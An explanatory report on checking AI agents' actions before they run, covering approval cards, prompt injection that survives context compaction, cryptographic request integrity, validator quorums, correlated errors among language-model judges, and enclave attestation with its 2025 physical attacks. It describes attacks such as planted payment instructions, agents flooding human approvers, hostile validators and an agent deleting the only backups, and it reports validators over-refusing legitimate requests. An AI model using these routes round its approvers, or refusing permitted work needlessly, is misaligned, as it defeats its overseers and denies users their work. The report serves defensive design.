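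The models differed widely in how often they refused harmless requests. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro refused 36% of them, while Gemini 4 Argon refused none and still refused every attack on the card. Unlike the credulous simulated approver, the models were little swayed by the agent's explanation. Removing it from the card changed at most 2 of the 34 decisions for any model.

A good card doesn't stop an agent from asking repeatedly. Even when the number of requests was limited, flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

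### The record of what the user asked for

In these tests, the approver could compare the card with the user's original wording of the task. A deployed validator may have to rely on a record that somebody else wrote. If that record contains the wrong account for supplier A, an accurate card for a payment to that account will look correct.

Some validators derive an agent's permissions directly from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a language model turn the request into a list of permitted tools with limits on their arguments. Progent assumes that the user wrote the latest message marked as coming from them.

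*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail in a long session. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the agent software performs compaction: it asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

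In the paper's main example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent reads a transaction containing a planted instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. When the session gets too long, it is summarised, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's next request and writes a new policy that permits one transfer to the attacker's account.

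Presenting the summary as a user message causes the failure. In banking tests, the new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when the summary appeared as a user message. When identical summaries appeared as tool results, the policy did not change in any of 28 runs.

Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write a new policy for each request, whereas the original software writes one per session. The summary could not influence a fixed policy, but such a policy would also block much legitimate work. Without any attack, agents completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 with a new policy for each request.

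The failure also occurs when the user has already given the right account. In another test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice contained a different account number as ordinary data, with no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a newer model, GPT-5.5, wrote the policy, this fell to 59%. When the policy came from the user's own messages, neither model's policy ever allowed that payment.

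### Why a better summary isn't enough

When the attacker's account came from a planted instruction, two recent models that wrote the summaries marked it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that included it. They mostly left the account unmarked when it appeared as plain data, because a notice with a false account number can look just like a real one.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any validator that sees only text, with nothing to indicate who wrote which part. Suppose a record containing an account number may come from a legitimate source or from an attacker. Let p_L be the chance that the validator allows a payment to that account when the source is legitimate, and p_A the chance when it is the attacker. Then

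p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the validator reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the attacker can imitate a real notice perfectly, the distance is 0, and the validator must allow the false account as often as it allows a genuine one. A more capable model or a better prompt can't change this, because the validator still has only the text to judge by.

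### Request integrity

The remedy is to give the validator the user's original messages, while the agent can keep reading the summary. Fei and colleagues define request integrity as the condition that, after compaction, the policy writer receives either exactly the authenticated items of the session so far, unaltered and in order, or nothing. Authenticated items are the user's messages and the outputs of any tools the operator has chosen to trust.

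Their system enforces this with message authentication codes:

1. When item i arrives, trusted code gives it the tag w = MAC(K₁, session, i, origin, text).
2. At compaction number b, a trusted program copies all m items unchanged into an ordered list R and computes σ = MAC(K₂, session, b, m, R).
3. Before anyone writes a new policy, a gate checks every tag, the order of the list, and whether m equals the number of items tagged so far. If a check fails, the agent may not make any calls.

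Each check guards against a different failure. Without the individual tags, a forged user message could enter the list. Without the tag on the whole list, an old request could reappear as a new one. Without the count, a message could go missing, such as one in which the user cancels the payment to supplier A.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate in 40 AgentDojo runs that contained attacks:

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker's account | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
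|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, without compaction | Full history | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The gate stopped every attack when the agent read the summary. The one attack that succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages had also succeeded without compaction. But in this benchmark, moving the summary (second row) did almost as well as the gate. The gate's advantage is clearer in the rent example. In every session, a policy based only on "pay this month's rent" did not specify the recipient, because the landlord's account number was in the earlier message.

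An agent also acted on the bad policies in the rent example. When the policy came from the summary, the agent paid the account in the notice in 33 of 80 runs. With the gate, it tried to pay that account 34 times, and the policy blocked every attempt.

OpenAI has adopted a simpler form of this separation. Since October 15, 2026, the program that reviews Codex's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues tested versions from before and after the change with summaries that falsely reported a pending payment request from the user. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 attacker payments, and the later one approved none.

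Fei and colleagues also built their own filter on the same principle, which removes summaries and passes on everything else marked as a user message. When everything stayed inside one program, the filter gave the policy writer the same text as the gate did in all 40 runs. When the messages passed through a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted old messages that the attacker had copied back in, but the gate did not. The gate also withstood all 608 trials of eight attacks designed against it, and its checks took at most 0.4 milliseconds per request. The tags are unnecessary if the agent can't write to where the system stores the user's messages.

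The researchers have tested the gate only on replayed benchmark sessions. It also can't check details that the user leaves to a document. In 5 or 6 of the 40 runs in which the agent read the summary, the gate's policy would still have allowed a payment or message to the attacker, because the user hadn't specified a recipient. If the user writes only "pay this invoice", the account number comes from the invoice, and authenticating the user's message doesn't show whether that number is right. The system must also authenticate the source of the number, for example by requiring the supplier to sign its invoices.

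## Valid approvals that are wrong, and the use of several validators

If supplier A signs its invoices, the validator can be sure that the account number came from supplier A, but the payment can still be wrong. Suppose the agreed price was 2,400 dollars. The clerk who typed the purchase order swapped two digits, and the supplier billed the 4,200 dollars on the order. The validator finds that the invoice and the order agree, and signs. The approval card shows the amount that will be paid, the hash matches, nobody has used the approval before, and the company pays 1,800 dollars too much.

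### Origin, permission and correctness

Anyone who relies on that approval relies on three separate claims: a particular key signed it, the signer was entitled to approve such a payment, and the payment was right.

Cryptography can establish which key signed, as long as the key has stayed secret. A policy sets what the validator may approve, for example payments of up to 10,000 dollars to listed suppliers. A signature can protect the policy from tampering, but a person has to decide what it permits. The payment met that policy and was still wrong, because neither the signature nor the policy includes the price the two companies had agreed.

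*Semantic Quorum Assurance* gives a more destructive example. An agent has to free disk space and finds a folder called `/backups/active/`. It takes "active" to mean backups that are still being written, but the folder holds the only usable copies of the production database. The command to delete them is well formed, and the agent's role permits it. A validator would have no reason to refuse the command without information about what the folder was for.

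A more rigorous policy check doesn't help with this. *FAVA* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to decide whether an agent's permissions cover a proposed action. The guarantee is relative to a graph of permissions, a fixed translation of the policy into formulas, and the action as it appears at the gateway. If someone grants too broad a permission, the solver will correctly conclude that a harmful action is allowed. In most of the attacks that still succeeded against SecureClaw, its rules likewise allowed the action, and the attacker chose the recipient.

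### When an attacker controls the validator

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what protection remains when the validator is hostile. In the pipeline, a supervisor, which is an ordinary program, passes each task to a researcher that gathers information, then to a validator that judges the request, and then to an executor that can change a database of 1,000 email records. The team wrote 60 tasks and labelled 24 of them unsafe.

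The main attack replaced the validator with a routine that approves everything without calling a model. The routine holds the secret key, so it can produce the token the executor requires.

The executor can verify the token, which carries a MAC and can be used only once, for one task. It can also check the proposed action against its own policy, without considering the validator's judgement. Every unsafe action ran when both checks were off, and none ran when both were on. Three runs with different random seeds gave the same result.

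Safin and colleagues then tested each check on its own. Against an attacker with the key, the policy alone stopped every attack and the token alone stopped none. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They ran this comparison with only one seed, but more seeds would be unlikely to change the result, because anyone with the key can make valid tokens. Replacing the MAC with a digital signature wouldn't have changed it either, because the attacker had taken over the component that signs. They didn't test an attacker without the key, which is the kind a token is meant to stop.

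The 0% for the policy is less impressive than it looks because, in the main runs, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used for scoring, which guaranteed the result. They repeated the attacks with a policy that did not use the labels, a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources, and again no unsafe action ran. But the same group wrote the tasks, the labels and both policies, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

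With a validator that approved everything, the executor's policy still let through all 36 safe tasks and blocked all 24 unsafe ones. An honest validator could not have improved on that, which limits how far the results from this benchmark carry over. Real validators are useful for actions that a list permits but that may still be wrong, such as a payment to a listed supplier at the wrong price. If a hostile validator with a key approved such an action, nothing else would block it.

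Safin and colleagues also tried a milder attack, in which the researcher agent retrieves a document containing an invented approval and the validator is an honest language model. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the invented approval also led it to reject 49% of the legitimate ones. Adding another model call to remove such claims before the validator read them reduced this to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's policy blocked them.

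So the validator's perfect record had come partly from refusing too much. The share of bad actions a validator approves is hard to interpret without the share of good actions it refuses. The test used blatant invented approvals and a single model, so these rates may not be typical.

### Requiring several signatures

A company that doesn't want to depend on one validator can require approvals from several. This rule is called a quorum, and its simplest form is a threshold, such as any two of three validators. A quorum makes it harder for one validator to approve anything alone. The executor's own policy separately limits what a hostile validator can approve.

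Zhu and colleagues describe these rules in a general way. For each protected action x, the policy lists the sets of signers that are sufficient to authorise it, written 𝒬ₓ. The executor accepts a proof if the signatures are bound to this exact action, are recent enough, and satisfy

Q ⊆ S for at least one Q in 𝒬ₓ

where S is the set of distinct signers whose signatures are authentic. A validator that signs twice still counts once. For a two-of-three rule, 𝒬ₓ contains the three possible pairs.

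One person may hold two keys, so *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, requires human approvers to be distinct people with distinct keys, each in a role that the policy allows. Whoever relies on the approval must set the policy and the directory of approvers independently, because an attacker could otherwise supply a directory containing the attacker's own keys. The draft treats a satisfied quorum as evidence of approval, "not a complete authorization decision".

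To measure how much a quorum protects, Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut:

κ(x) = min |Q| over all Q in 𝒬ₓ

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker has to compromise to get a valid proof for a false claim. One example is a 100-dollar expense claim that the records show nobody approved. If one signature is enough, the cut is 1. Under a two-of-three rule, it is 2. Exceptions also count, so if the rule is "any two managers, or the director alone", the cut is 1, however many managers there are.

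The number is valid only if signers hold their keys independently, nobody shares or forges a key, and, as with a single validator, every route to the action passes through the check. If all three keys sit on the same server, a single break-in exposes them all, although the formula still gives 2.

Honest signers must also never sign an unsupported false claim, which is a strong assumption about people and a stronger one about language models. A misleading invoice could persuade two honest validators to sign, giving the attacker a valid proof without compromising anyone. The authority cut counts corrupted signers, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes a system tolerates.

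Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 4 Maverick on 80 tasks, using rules that required one signer, two named signers, or two of three. No false claim led to an action until the number of compromised signers reached the number the rule required, at which point every false claim did. The tool had verified a correct proof but could not check whether the claim was true.

The evidence about model behaviour here is thin. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super produced well-formed answers but didn't behave as the controls required, so the researchers left them out. The rates for Llama therefore come from a model they chose partly because it behaved as expected. The tool lets through false claims with valid proofs regardless of the model.

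The separate test with invalid proofs showed much larger differences between models. Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in just over half of the trials, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Because the gate blocked every such request, a company that counted only completed actions would have seen no difference between the four models. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model the true state of the records, and it always chose a safe next step. This suggests that many of the bad requests came from missing information, although no model had to find that information without help.

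Signatures can make a model more likely to act on false claims. In a study of 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims that came through an authenticated delegation. When the claim was false, the authenticated version made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron choose the protected action more often, by 33 to 42 percentage points. It raised the rate for true claims by about as much, so the models were no better at telling true claims from false ones. A later test that presented only the source's identity, without any delegated authority, gave mixed results, so the authority may have mattered more than the authentication.

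This is a reason to keep validators from seeing one another's votes. A validator that reads "approved and signed by finance" may simply agree, and the second signature would then add almost nothing to the first.

### Three validators and a shared fault

Suppose each of three validators wrongly approves 5% of bad payments. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two approve the same bad payment is

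3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or 0.725%, about a seventh of the rate for one validator.

Now let a shared fault make all three err together in 2% of cases, while each still errs in 5% of cases overall. In the other 98% they err independently with some probability q. Since 0.02 + 0.98q = 0.05, q is about 0.0306. The chance that at least two approve a bad payment becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × [3q²(1 − q) + q³] ≈ 0.0227

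or about 2.3%, three times the figure for independent errors. Nearly nine tenths of those failures come from the shared fault. Each validator looks exactly as reliable as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

A stricter rule doesn't remove the shared fault, and it makes refusals of good payments more common. The last column assumes that each validator also refuses 5% of good payments, independently of the others.

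| Rule | Authority cut | Bad payments approved, independent errors | Bad payments approved, shared fault | Good payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2 | 0.725% | 2.3% | 0.725% |
| All three | 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 14.3% |

Adding validators does not remove the errors they share. With nine validators and a majority rule, independent errors would let through about 0.003% of bad payments, but a fault common to all nine would still let through 2%.

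### How independent language models are

A shared fault of this size is realistic for language models. In the example, the correlation between any two validators' errors is about 0.39. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Kohli converted the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

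n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it to three independent votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while a panel of equally accurate but independent judges would have been right on about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven.

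People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. Approving a payment is also a different task. But the effective number was still about two when the same kind of panel chose the better of two answers. The effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, so they were noticeably more independent of one another than the models were.

Other panels give similar numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 effective judges for a panel of ten openly available models, and 2.89 on a safety dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still did better than any of its members, so a panel with a low effective number can be useful, but its reliability can't be calculated as though the votes were independent.

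A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, against 90.5% for the best model alone. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so giving every validator a veto could catch errors that most of them miss. It would also block a good payment whenever a single validator objected by mistake. If 15 validators each independently refused 5% of good payments, requiring unanimous approval would block more than half of them.

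### Shared models, prompts and evidence

The most obvious reason for validators to make the same errors is that they share a model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many of a company's agents may run on the same foundation model and so have the same weaknesses. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families. Choosing validators from different families therefore reduces the correlation but leaves most of it in place.

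Models with different brand names may also be the same underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no connection between them had been publicly stated. The paper also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. If that still holds for newer models, choosing the strongest model from each company will produce validators that make fewer errors, but their errors will be more correlated. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three providers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

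Using different prompts adds less variety than using different models. *SynthAVE* concluded that a new prompt for the same model added little compared with a new model family. If all three validators also share a prompt that omits a check, such as comparing the invoice with the delivery note, they may all skip it.

Shared evidence is a harder problem, because even perfect validators can't correct for it. All three would approve the 4,200-dollar payment, since the invoice and the purchase order are genuine and agree with each other. Replacing one validator with a person wouldn't help if that person read the same two documents. In the Bybit theft, three executives signed after apparently relying on the same altered page.

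The evidence can also change on its way to the validators. Zhu and colleagues found that a message's route had little effect when its final text stayed the same, and none of 27 comparisons met their standard for a large effect. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the rate at which GPT-5.4's false claims led to completed actions differed by 33 points between two of the routes. Valid proofs almost always arrived intact, so checking them wouldn't have revealed the rewriting. If one agent summarises the case for all the validators, any errors in its summary reach all of them.

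*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes SARA, a system that restricts what may count as evidence. When an agent proposes a call with side effects, SARA checks it against the user's original authorisation and a record of earlier calls. Only calls that SARA allowed and that then ran successfully enter this record as support, which excludes the agent's own plans. Tool results count as data and can never grant authority.

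This kind of rule addresses the failure in which a summary listed a blocked payment as unfinished work, because a blocked call can't become evidence just by appearing in the history. It doesn't protect against the typing error. The agent was allowed to read the purchase order and did so successfully, so the wrong price enters the record as properly obtained evidence.

The direct remedy is to give at least one validator a different source. In the invoice example, that could be the supplier's original quotation, which shows 2,400 dollars. A simple program that compared the quotation with the invoice would catch an error that three capable models would miss if they read only the invoice and the order.

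### Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, or SQA, is the most developed attempt to build correlated error into the approval rule itself. It governs changes to cloud systems, such as opening a firewall or deleting a backup, and works as follows:

1. The generator submits the proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a signed record of what it observed and did.
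2. A trusted control program estimates how much harm the change could do and selects the validators.
3. Each validator examines the proposal in its sandbox and signs its vote, together with hashes of the proposal and the evidence and the current version number of the system.
4. The control program combines the signatures into one compact proof, and the executor checks the proof before making the change.

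The estimate of harm combines five scores between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

B is the share of the system affected, P the level of privilege required, I how irreversible the change is, D the sensitivity of the data, and U the uncertainty caused by old or missing evidence. The operator sets the weights γ, λ and η. Taking the maximum instead of the average keeps an irreversible deletion high-risk even if it touches no sensitive data. For example, with R₀ = 0.8, U = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the uncertainty raises R to 0.85.

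Each validator i has a weight wᵢ for its expertise and a confidence score cᵢ that the control program derives from its past accuracy. The proposal passes only if

Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ(R), summed over the validators that approve

A validator in a critical role, such as security, can also veto the proposal by rejecting it with enough confidence. No two validators in the quorum may have an error correlation above a limit ε(R). As R rises, the required total τ increases and the limit ε decreases.

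The executor independently repeats the selection of validators. Without this step, an attacker who controlled the program that collects the votes could keep asking validators until it found enough lenient ones, and every signature would still be valid.

The paper distinguishes gate integrity from the safety of approved changes. Gate integrity extends the guarantee for a single validator to a quorum, so no change happens without the required votes. The safety of approved changes is probabilistic, and the paper estimates it from tests.

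Those tests used 500 invented scenarios. The researchers set aside 100 to calibrate the system and ran each remaining safe or unsafe scenario five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The generator reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two of 600 trials, a large improvement on each alternative. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the 18.5% comes from a generator that checks its own work and the paper has no comparison with one separate, well-instructed validator. Part of the gain may therefore come from separating the reviewer from the author rather than from voting.

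The row for copies of one model has a similar problem. These validators all used a compact, fast model, while the full system also had access to two leading ones, so the 21.0% reflects a weaker model as well as the lack of variety. The full system approved 6.9% of unsafe changes when the researchers removed its diversity requirements, and 3.7% when they removed its vetoes.

Roles mattered more. When generic instructions replaced roles such as security auditor, database administrator and backup reviewer, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% and refusals of safe changes to 15.1%. SQA's roles tell validators to look for different hazards, and its design lets each validator read different data, which may explain why roles helped here although *SynthAVE* found that new prompts add little.

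The roles also fitted the test unusually well. For example, the unsafe scenarios included deleting the only backup, and the panel had a backup reviewer. The same researchers wrote the scenarios, labels and roles, so more of the validators would probably miss a hazard that nobody had thought of.

The researchers tested the effect of coinciding errors by resampling the votes with a statistical model and varying the correlation between validators. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. At the correlation that Kohli measured, the simulated rate would be between 0.4% and 0.8%.

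That is probably too optimistic for a fault such as a wrong purchase order. The same correlation between pairs can arise from many small overlaps or from rare events that cause every validator to err at once, and a quorum offers much less protection against the rare events. The paper acknowledges that its pairwise measure can miss failures that involve three or more validators.

The correlations are hard to estimate. The calibration set contained only 30 unsafe scenarios, spread over three kinds of system. If each validator wrongly approves one unsafe change in ten, it would make about three errors on this set, far too few to show which validators tend to fail together. A company could collect more cases over time, but older cases would become less relevant as the underlying models changed.

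The median delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, which went to two validators, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, which went to seven. The cost per check rose from about half a cent to eight cents. That is cheap for a change to a production database, but the delay is far too long for a decision that a system makes thousands of times a second.

SQA also needs an emergency procedure, because a model provider outage may make a quorum impossible. The paper recommends a human override with strong authentication, logging and a later review. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, an override is another set of signers sufficient to authorise the action. If one person can use it alone, the authority cut is 1, even for changes that normally need seven validators.

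## Evidence about which program approved and by what rule

The signature on the approval for supplier A's 4,200 dollars shows that someone used a particular private key, but not which program used it. The executor treats the owner of that key as the validator only because an administrator once entered the matching public key in the executor's settings. If another program has since obtained the private key, the executor can't distinguish that program's signatures from the validator's.

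### Who holds the key

The simplest place to store the key is in a file on the validator's computer. Anyone who can read the file can copy the key, possibly without leaving a trace. Wang's prototype had this weakness.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that signs with a key but never releases it. To misuse the key, an attacker needs continued access to the device, and the owner can end the misuse by cutting off that access. But an HSM signs whatever an authorised program sends it, so someone who takes over the validator's server can have the HSM sign an approval for any payment.

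An enclave can hold both the key and the program that controls when it is used. The executor then needs evidence that the key belongs to that program and that the enclave is genuine. Attestation is meant to provide this evidence.

### Attesting a validator step by step

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes remote attestation as a way for software to demonstrate to a remote party that it started properly on a platform. Intel's TDX technology protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. AMD's SEV-SNP does the same, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program. The details differ, but attesting the payment validator goes roughly as follows:

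1. **Measure the software.** The platform loads the validator into protected memory and hashes what it loads. This hash, M, is called the measurement.
2. **Create a key.** The validator generates a private key sk and a public key pk inside the protected memory. The private key never leaves it.
3. **Send a challenge.** The executor sends a fresh random number r.
4. **Sign the evidence.** The validator gives the platform H(pk ‖ r), and the platform signs it together with M and its own version: quote = Sign(ak, (M, H(pk ‖ r), version)). Here ak is the platform's attestation key, which a chain of certificates links to the chipmaker.
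5. **Check the quote.** The executor checks the signature and certificates, compares M with the value it expects, and makes sure the platform is up to date. It also recomputes H(pk ‖ r).
6. **Accept approvals.** From then on, the executor accepts approvals signed with sk.

The challenge stops an attacker from presenting an old quote, perhaps from a version of the validator with a known fault. Including pk is just as important, because without it the server's owner could present a genuine quote from the real validator alongside their own key.

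The acceptance in step 6 needs a time limit, because someone may later find a fault in the platform. If the validator restarts and creates a new key, it also needs a new quote. Otherwise, the executor can keep the result of the check and verify only the signature on the approval for each payment.

### What a measurement covers

According to Intel (2024), a TDX attestation proves that the virtual machine started from the expected image, that later measurements are as expected, and that the machine runs on a genuine, fully up-to-date TDX platform. These facts are about the machine and its software, not about a particular payment.

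If the validator is a language model, its decision depends on the surrounding program, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt and the payment policy. The evidence covers each of these only if the platform included it in the initial hash, or if the program adds its hash to a later measurement before using it. If the validator reads its policy from an ordinary file, M is the same whether the payment limit is 10,000 dollars or 10 million. If it sends the invoice to a model run by an outside company, M covers only the program that makes the call.

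Someone also has to know which software a given M stands for. This is easy when the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets the same bytes. Cloud providers often don't meet these conditions, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Google publishes the startup software for its protected machines as a signed program without the source code. Microsoft's main TDX measurement covers Microsoft's own intermediate layer, and a separate virtual chip measures the customer's operating system. On Google's cloud, the host also supplies configuration tables containing code that the protected machine runs, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. A customer's machine could therefore match every published value and still run code that nobody has checked.

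A program can also gain abilities after someone has approved it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is certified to write code and run tests, and later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program hasn't changed, so evidence about the program stays valid. A validator that gained a supplier lookup tool would have the same problem.

Zhou's remedy is a certificate that names the model and contains a hash of the complete list of tools. The system grants access only while the hash of the tools in use matches the one in the certificate. Checking a certificate took about 97 microseconds. For tools with public source code, the hash covers the code, but for closed tools it covers only the public description, so a supplier could change what a closed tool does without changing the hash.

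Even a complete measurement doesn't cover the validator's inputs, such as the supplier list, or how the program behaves after it starts. If a fault lets a malformed invoice take over the running program, M still describes the software that started. M also doesn't show whether the validator judges well, because a careless model can be measured as precisely as a careful one. In the case of the mistyped purchase order, where 2,400 dollars became 4,200, attestation would have succeeded at every step.

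### Why an attested machine still needs approvals

An agent's actions still need separate approval even if attestation can show that its software is genuine. *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) illustrates this with an attested AI system that sends a request to pay 50,000 dollars to account B. Attestation can establish which hardware and software produced the request, but whether the payment is permissible depends on the account, the amount, the current policy and the state of the records.

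Das also describes a case in which the executor accepts the machine's attestation, and the machine then reads outside data and proposes an action. When circumstances change, the machine proposes a different action. The attestation is the same for both, so it can't be a reason to allow one and refuse the other.

Like the approvals described so far, the draft's approval is tied to the hash of one action, but it can also contain a reference to the attestation result. An executor could use that reference to refuse approvals from a machine whose attestation it no longer accepts.

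Das is an independent researcher, and the document is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone may submit such a draft to the IETF, the body that writes many internet standards. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists Das's draft among related drafts, separately from those the working group has taken on. The draft describes an architecture but doesn't test it. Its main argument follows from what a quote contains, so it doesn't need a test.

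### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory of servers with enclaves. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports the first, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. KU Leuven announced the second, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with colleagues in Britain. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, an attack on newer servers by the group behind WireTap.

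| Attack | Technologies attacked | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under 1,000 dollars | Extracted an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros | Gained access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 1,000 dollars | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |

All three attacks require physical access to the server so that the attacker can fit a small device between the memory and the motherboard. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but an enclave is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control.

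Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a compromise in server chip design. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers could protect 512 megabytes of memory, while those on servers can protect a terabyte. To reach that size, the designers gave up protection against someone altering the memory or restoring its old contents. They also chose encryption that always turns the same data in the same place into the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without the encryption key.

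Losing an attestation key is more serious than losing one validator's signing key. An attacker who has the attestation key can sign a quote containing any measurement, for a program running on any computer, and the quote will pass every check in step 5. The attacker could run a program that approves every payment and present it with the real validator's measurement. Replacing the validator's signing key wouldn't help, because the attacker could produce a quote for a new key too.

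Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with realistic software. They presented a different computer's attestation as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's attestation for confidential computing while running the work with no hardware protection.

The chipmakers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel had described this limit in 2021 and didn't plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It pointed out that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After the third attack, Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A software fix may not be possible, since Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues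 that it can't change the memory encryption on current processors through an update.

These attacks matter little to a company that runs the validator in its own locked server room and trusts the staff there, because someone who hides an instruction in an invoice can't fit a device inside the server. They matter most when a company relies on a validator running on another company's hardware and uses attestation to avoid having to trust that company. The hardware's owner is then the possible attacker and has all the physical access the attacks need.

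### Evidence about who owns the machine

Attestation therefore works better with evidence of where the machine is and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. Intel also advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the machines are physically protected.

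*Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses two independent chains of evidence. One comes from the protected virtual machine, and the other from a security chip, physical or virtual, whose certificate the cloud provider issues. An attacker who has extracted an Intel attestation key in a private laboratory would still lack the evidence that depends on the provider's certificate.

In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a simpler document, a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. An Intel quote already contains an identifier for the machine. The executor's checking software finds out which company operates the machine by looking for an ownership statement with the same identifier. The signer is the owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager, rather than Intel.

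These statements can go out of date, for example if the owner sells the machine. The draft recommends short periods of validity, but Intel's software creates statements that are valid for five years by default. According to the forum post, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which invalidates old statements. Intel had not yet released the tools at the time of the post. The ownership proposal is also an individual draft, and the IETF page lists a new version from September 2026.

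An ownership statement shows whose guards, locks and employees the executor is trusting, but it doesn't rule out tampering with the machine. The forum post compares Google, Microsoft and Amazon and similarly concludes that customers of all three still have to trust the operator.

Running three validators on three companies' hardware, and requiring two of the three to approve, can reduce that dependence because an insider at one company can't approve a payment alone. As with any quorum, each validator needs its own key, and the validators can still make the same errors.

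### Signatures from the model's provider

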